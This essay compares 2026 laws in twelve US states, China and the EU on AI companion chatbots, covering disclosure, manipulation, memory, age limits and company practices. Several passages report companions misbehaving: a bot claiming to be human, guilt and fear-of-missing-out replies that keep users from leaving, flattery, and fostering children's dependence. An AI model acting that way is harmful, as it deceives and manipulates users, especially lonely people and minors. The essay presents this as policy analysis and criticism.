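*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve American states had passed by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii have taken effect. Most cover chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but five cover any bot that simulates human conversation. The wider definition includes more of the systems people use, since most adults who use AI socially name a general-purpose model as their companion. It is unclear whether California's and New York's laws cover these models, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

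Congress was still divided in late September. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that in June the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would let states set stricter rules. A Senate committee then advanced four rival bills, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

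Senators have also proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would require AI vendors to build parental controls (eWeek, *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*), and the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require companies to assess risks to children before launch and every year afterwards (Office of Senator John Curtis, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, 2026). The state laws may not last, because a September draft of a broader Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress is unlikely to act on AI risks before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

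China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's character and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The EU's AI Act already requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but no EU law deals specifically with companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would change that for minors. It is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it.

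The table sorts the main rules by what they act on. A dash means that the law has no major provision of that kind.

| Law | Disclosure | Manipulation | Warmth and memory | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, in force | At the start and every three hours | – | – | – |
| California, in force | If users could be misled; every three hours for known minors | – | – | Warning that companions may not suit some minors |
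| Washington, from 2027 | No claims to be human, to any user | Limits for minors | – | – |
| China, in force | AI label; reminders about long use | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit | No excessive catering to users | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| EU AI Act, in force | Unless it is obvious | No seriously harmful manipulation | – | – |
| EU KIDS Act, proposed | – | No design likely to make minors dependent | No reuse of minors' past conversations by default | Parental tools for under-13s |

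All twelve state laws also require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. If a user keeps expressing such thoughts after seeing the crisis information, Oregon's law requires the company to intervene again in a way that draws on clinical expertise. No trial has shown how many deaths such protocols prevent, but they hardly affect other users, so lawmakers don't need much evidence to justify them.

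### Telling users it is a machine

New York requires companies to notify users that they aren't talking to a human when a conversation begins, and again at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, SB 243, requires a notice only if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

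Few people will see these later reminders. The British and American adults in *Self-Expansion Through AI* spent about five and a half hours a week with their companion, which is 47 minutes a day if spread evenly, well short of the three hours needed to trigger one. The reminders would mostly appear to the heaviest users, who worry lawmakers most but are among the least likely to need to be told that their companion is software.

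China set a two-hour interval for reminders, but accounts differ on when they apply. Latham & Watkins says they are for users who show signs of excessive dependence, whereas Xinhua says they follow any two hours of continuous use. No experiment supports the two-hour interval, and no study has clearly shown that reminders weaken attachment.

Washington's law does more to prevent false beliefs. From 2027, companies must stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid such claims only to minors, as Tobey and colleagues explain. The Nastia chatbot that called itself flesh and blood would break Washington's rule. A chatbot playing Oscar Wilde might also break it by insisting that he is a man as part of a story, unless regulators require a truthful answer only when the user sincerely wants one.

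Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless the circumstances make it obvious. Most people who download an AI girlfriend may know that it is AI, and a company could argue that the exception therefore applies. But the company could hardly rely on the exception if the character denies being AI when someone asks.

The main argument for these rules is that companies shouldn't lie to their users, which most defenders of attachment also accept. That principle justifies a ban on false claims even without proof that the ban reduces attachment, but repeated reminders need some evidence of benefit because they interrupt people who already know they are talking to an AI.

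### Manipulation and dependence

Ten of the twelve state laws give minors extra protection. They usually require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content, rewards for spending more time with the chatbot, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help.

China's ban on manipulation also covers adults. Companies may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships, or design a service to replace real social contact. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not keep them talking.

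The rule on leaving best fits the experiments because it would cover even the reply that De Freitas and colleagues found most effective, which plays on the fear of missing out. Those experiments tested adults, yet most American rules against manipulation protect only minors. Companies should not be allowed to use such a reply on adults just because adults can perhaps ignore it more easily than children can.

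Some evidence also supports China's ban on excessive catering. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an affirming model left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. Ambrose advises American lawmakers not to scapegoat sycophancy. The effects found so far are small, so a heavy penalty for an occasional flattering reply would be unreasonable. But the evidence against flattery is stronger than the evidence against most other companion features, and a companion can flatter less without becoming cold.

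The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation only if it could cause significant harm. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, as saying that this ban covers all AI systems, including chatbots. But a guilt appeal that keeps someone in a chat 26 seconds longer would hardly count as significant harm, even if it happened every night. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble".

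Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act sets a lower threshold for minors. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Small companies would be exempt from the monitoring, which is questionable because a company with few employees can still run a companion that many children use.

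Roeingh reads the article as an attempt to prevent dependence without restricting companionship. The Commission's public description is stronger. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. A company might keep a warm companion for teenagers based on the article's text but withdraw it based on Virkkunen's statement.

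#### The problem of vague thresholds

Roeingh gives an example of why the threshold is hard to apply. A companion recalls that a child felt lonely the day before, tells them it missed them and promises that it will always be available. It also invites the child to return whenever other people don't seem to understand them. Each message seems harmless, but over several months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of on people. The same messages might also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

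He also points out that Article 14 doesn't mention how companies train their models, although training can make a model empathetic and agreeable. This gap matters less than it seems because the article covers the system's behaviour. A company whose training produces a possessive companion would have to fix the training or filter the replies.

The vagueness is a more serious problem, because a company can't observe months of use before it launches a product. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by naming a few tests. One test could repeat the audit of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, which would be inexpensive and give a clear result. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues would come closer to measuring dependence, but most companies couldn't run one for every update, and testing a possibly harmful companion on children would raise ethical problems.

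Chinese officials often publish technical standards that explain how to comply with a general rule. While China's rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test for deciding whether a conversation counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe its three criteria:

- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
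- Its replies follow a structured empathetic style.

A conversation that met any two of the criteria would come under the rules. This test is more precise than asking whether a chatbot simulates a relationship, but it may cover too much. An assistant that detects a student's frustration and slows down its explanation of algebra meets the first two criteria. The final rules exclude education and work assistants, which addresses some of these cases.

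#### Lawsuits and fines

California relies partly on lawsuits. Users who suffer an injury because a company broke SB 243 can claim their actual losses or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 people each proved one violation, the company would owe at least:

10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

The largest fine under China's rules is only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even if a violation harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also suspend a service, which would hurt a large company far more than the fine. App stores must check that a companion app has passed a safety assessment before listing it.

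California's approach lets companies choose their own methods, but a user may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused an injury. China's approach gives regulators more control over the methods, which helps only if regulators choose good ones. In February, Singer and Sheehan noted that nobody had yet tested either approach at scale.

### The conflict over memory

A companion that remembers past chats seems to know its user. Article 14 of the EU proposal would stop companions and general chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, unless safety requires it. The Commission argues that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

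The safety exception exists because forgetting can be dangerous. Roeingh imagines a child who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot one evening. If the chatbot has forgotten this by the next day, it may treat "I'm tired of everything" as a complaint about homework. But a company can't know in advance which conversations will matter, so to use the exception it would have to scan all of them and keep some. The child would then get less privacy than the general rule suggests.

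Memory can also reveal dependence. A companion that keeps no memory from one day to the next can't detect that a 12-year-old has come back every evening for a month and no longer mentions any friends. A log of when the child used the app would show the nightly visits without recording what the child said, but it wouldn't show that the child had stopped mentioning friends. Article 14 therefore calls for companies to prevent dependence but limits one way they could detect it.

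A company could partly resolve the conflict by storing safety notes separately from the companion's memory. The companion would not retain its conversations, but a safety system would keep a brief note, such as the date the child mentioned self-harm, and delete it after a few weeks. The note would make the companion respond more carefully if the child seemed upset again.

If a companion remembered only moments of despair, a lonely child could learn that talking about suicide was the way to be remembered. The company that makes it could reduce this risk by having the companion gently ask how the child is feeling without mentioning the earlier conversation. Researchers haven't tested such a system with children.

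The restriction on memory would also inconvenience some children. Because it covers general chatbots, a dyslexic pupil might have to explain every day how they like their text laid out. The rule applies only by default, which suggests that someone could switch memory on, but the Commission would need to decide whether that should be the child or a parent.

The restriction is a precaution against dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on how people felt about the model, although that trial involved adults and lasted only a month. Privacy is a stronger reason for the rule, but a law can protect privacy without limiting a companion's memory. China lets users copy and delete their chat histories and generally requires companies to get users' consent before sharing them. It also requires separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information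 from chats. The draft had required consent for training on any user conversations, a requirement Singer and Sheehan expected companies to resist.

### Who may use a companion

China prohibits virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companions. Companies must offer a minors' mode that includes time limits. They must also let parents receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block characters and limit spending.

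Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, could exclude minors from many more products. It bars a company from offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent harm. Since a language model can produce almost anything with persistent prompting, a cautious company might decide it can't offer any companion to minors in Connecticut.

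The EU proposal would let children under 13 use AI companions under parental controls but generally bar them from holding accounts on certain social media. Galissaire questions this difference and argues that evidence should support it. A European Parliament committee had called for a stricter rule, with a minimum age of 16 for companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The British government plans to restrict sexual role-play and "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s, including on general chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*.

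These limits all rest mainly on precaution. No trial has compared children who use companions with similar children who don't, and the experiment with Robovie gave little support to a cut-off at 13. A precaution can still be reasonable when the possible harm to a child is grave, but lawmakers should then say they are guessing and fund research to find out whether they are right.

A law that bars only romantic companions may also miss other risks, since the signs of disruption that Agarwal and colleagues found were especially common among people who used AI as a coach or guardian. This is a reason for rules to cover what a companion does, such as discouraging a child from seeing friends, as well as the role it plays.

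The Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance* raises another objection to age limits, in the context of online protection generally. Age limits change who encounters a system without changing the system, and people are still vulnerable after they turn 18. This is a good reason to protect adults from manipulation too, but a weak argument against age limits, since a society can restrict something for children and also regulate it for adults.

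#### Checking ages

A company can't treat minors differently unless it can identify them. Colorado requires companies to make a commercially reasonable attempt to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only when it is proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach sexual content. Most of the other states' protections apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

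Age checks are especially intrusive on a companion app, where people talk about their marriages, illnesses and sexuality. If the company also holds a copy of their passport, a leak could link those conversations to their legal names. Ambrose proposes that parents instead set a child flag once on a device. The device would then signal to apps that the user is under age without identifying anyone. The bill for the SAFE KIDS Act includes a similar "age signal".

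A flag would protect adults' privacy much better than passport checks, but it works only if parents set it and children don't borrow another phone. It would do least for neglected or loosely supervised children, who may also be the most likely to turn to a companion. Regulators could accept a flag for ordinary conversation and require stronger checks only for sexual role-play, where the case for excluding children is clearest.

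Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill's parental controls would impose a single approach on households that differ widely. Lawmakers could answer this objection by requiring companies to offer the controls and letting parents decide whether to use them.

#### Older users

China is unusual in having rules for older people. Companies must offer them guidance on healthy use, display clear warnings and respond promptly when they ask for help. The draft rules would also have banned companions from imitating an older user's relatives, but according to Latham & Watkins, the ban in the final rules applies only to minors.

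The change lets a widow talk to a companion modelled on her late husband. Sorell and Draper would presumably approve, as long as she understands what it is and nobody uses the voice to sell her things. But if she has dementia and thinks her husband has come home, the final rules seem to give her little protection beyond a warning label, which she may not understand.

### How Chinese companies responded

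Several companies removed companions from their general assistants. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance removed them from Doubao, and Alibaba from Qianwen, on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Adults lost access too, although the rules allow them to have companions. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that other chatbots then had an influx of users, and their operators began asking for identity documents.

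The companies may have wanted to keep their assistants outside the law, because an assistant that offers no ongoing emotional interaction doesn't need the safety assessment, the mode for minors or the monitoring for dependence. If so, the rules had an effect that their supporters may not have intended. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expected the rules to push companies from maximising engagement towards healthier relationships between people and AI. The largest companies first responded by separating companions from their assistants, which moved some attached users to other apps without making any companion healthier.

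Doubao gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before deleting it on 15 October, whereas Qianwen shut its service immediately. Researchers could study how people cope with losing a companion by comparing what users of the two services posted before and after the closures, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with Replika. If Doubao's users expressed less grief, that would support the advice to wind companions down gradually. But the two groups may have differed from the start, so researchers would have to check how attached each was beforehand.

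China's rules require companies to give advance notice, where possible, when they close a companion service. The rules also give users the right to copy their chat histories. Both are among the protections that *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends.

### What developers tell their models

Most of these laws change little about companions for adults. In New York, the housebound woman would get a notice that her companion isn't human, and in the EU she might not get one. The company that trained the companion mainly determines how it answers when she says she loves it.

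OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world. Under this section, models should avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, including with users who are lonely or feel close to the model. That December, OpenAI added principles for teenagers that rule out immersive romantic role-play.

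Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it may give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Even when playing a character, Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

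When a user declares love, both approaches imply that the model should answer kindly, be honest about what it is and not use the feeling to keep the person talking. Neither requires it to reject the user. If someone relies only on the model, it should keep helping and encourage other relationships, without making them a condition of its help.

Both approaches would probably allow the housebound woman's evening conversations, because she knows what her companion is, would endorse the habit on reflection, and isn't replacing anyone with it. But advice to seek out other people can be tactless when illness has already cut her off from them. A model that urged her every evening to call a friend would follow the letter of either document and still make her feel worse. It would do better to ask once whether there is anyone she would like to see more of, and remember the answer.

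#### Testing for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The company distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to the distinction between attachment and dependence, and it does not count fondness as a harm.

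OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations, replies from an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

The replies improved a lot, but the test doesn't measure effects on users. Someone who tells a model they prefer it to people could get an acceptable answer every time and still come to prefer it more each month. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues found effects that appeared only after weeks of use, such as a change in people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. OpenAI could look for such effects by following volunteers who use a new model for a month before its general release.

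In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI also asks governments to require proportionate safeguards, age checks that protect privacy and safety policies for under-18s. The company already has policies for teenagers, so such a law would probably cost it less than it would cost competitors that have none. That doesn't make the proposal wrong. However, it concentrates on minors and would leave AI companions for adults largely to the companies' discretion.

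#### What companion companies permit

Companion companies have different incentives. Replika lets subscribers choose an AI spouse, and that product would be less appealing if the spouse kept encouraging them to seek other company. But Flourish shows that a companion company can operate without manipulating users when they say goodbye. Character.AI has ended open-ended chats for minors, though not for adults.

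When makers of general assistants discourage reliance, users who want more affection can move to a companion app with weaker rules, as some users in China did when Doubao and Qianwen closed their companions. A law that sets the same minimum for every company would stop the least careful ones from winning those users with chatbots that plead with them to stay. It would work best if it covered adults and applied to what a chatbot does, whether its maker calls it a companion or an assistant.
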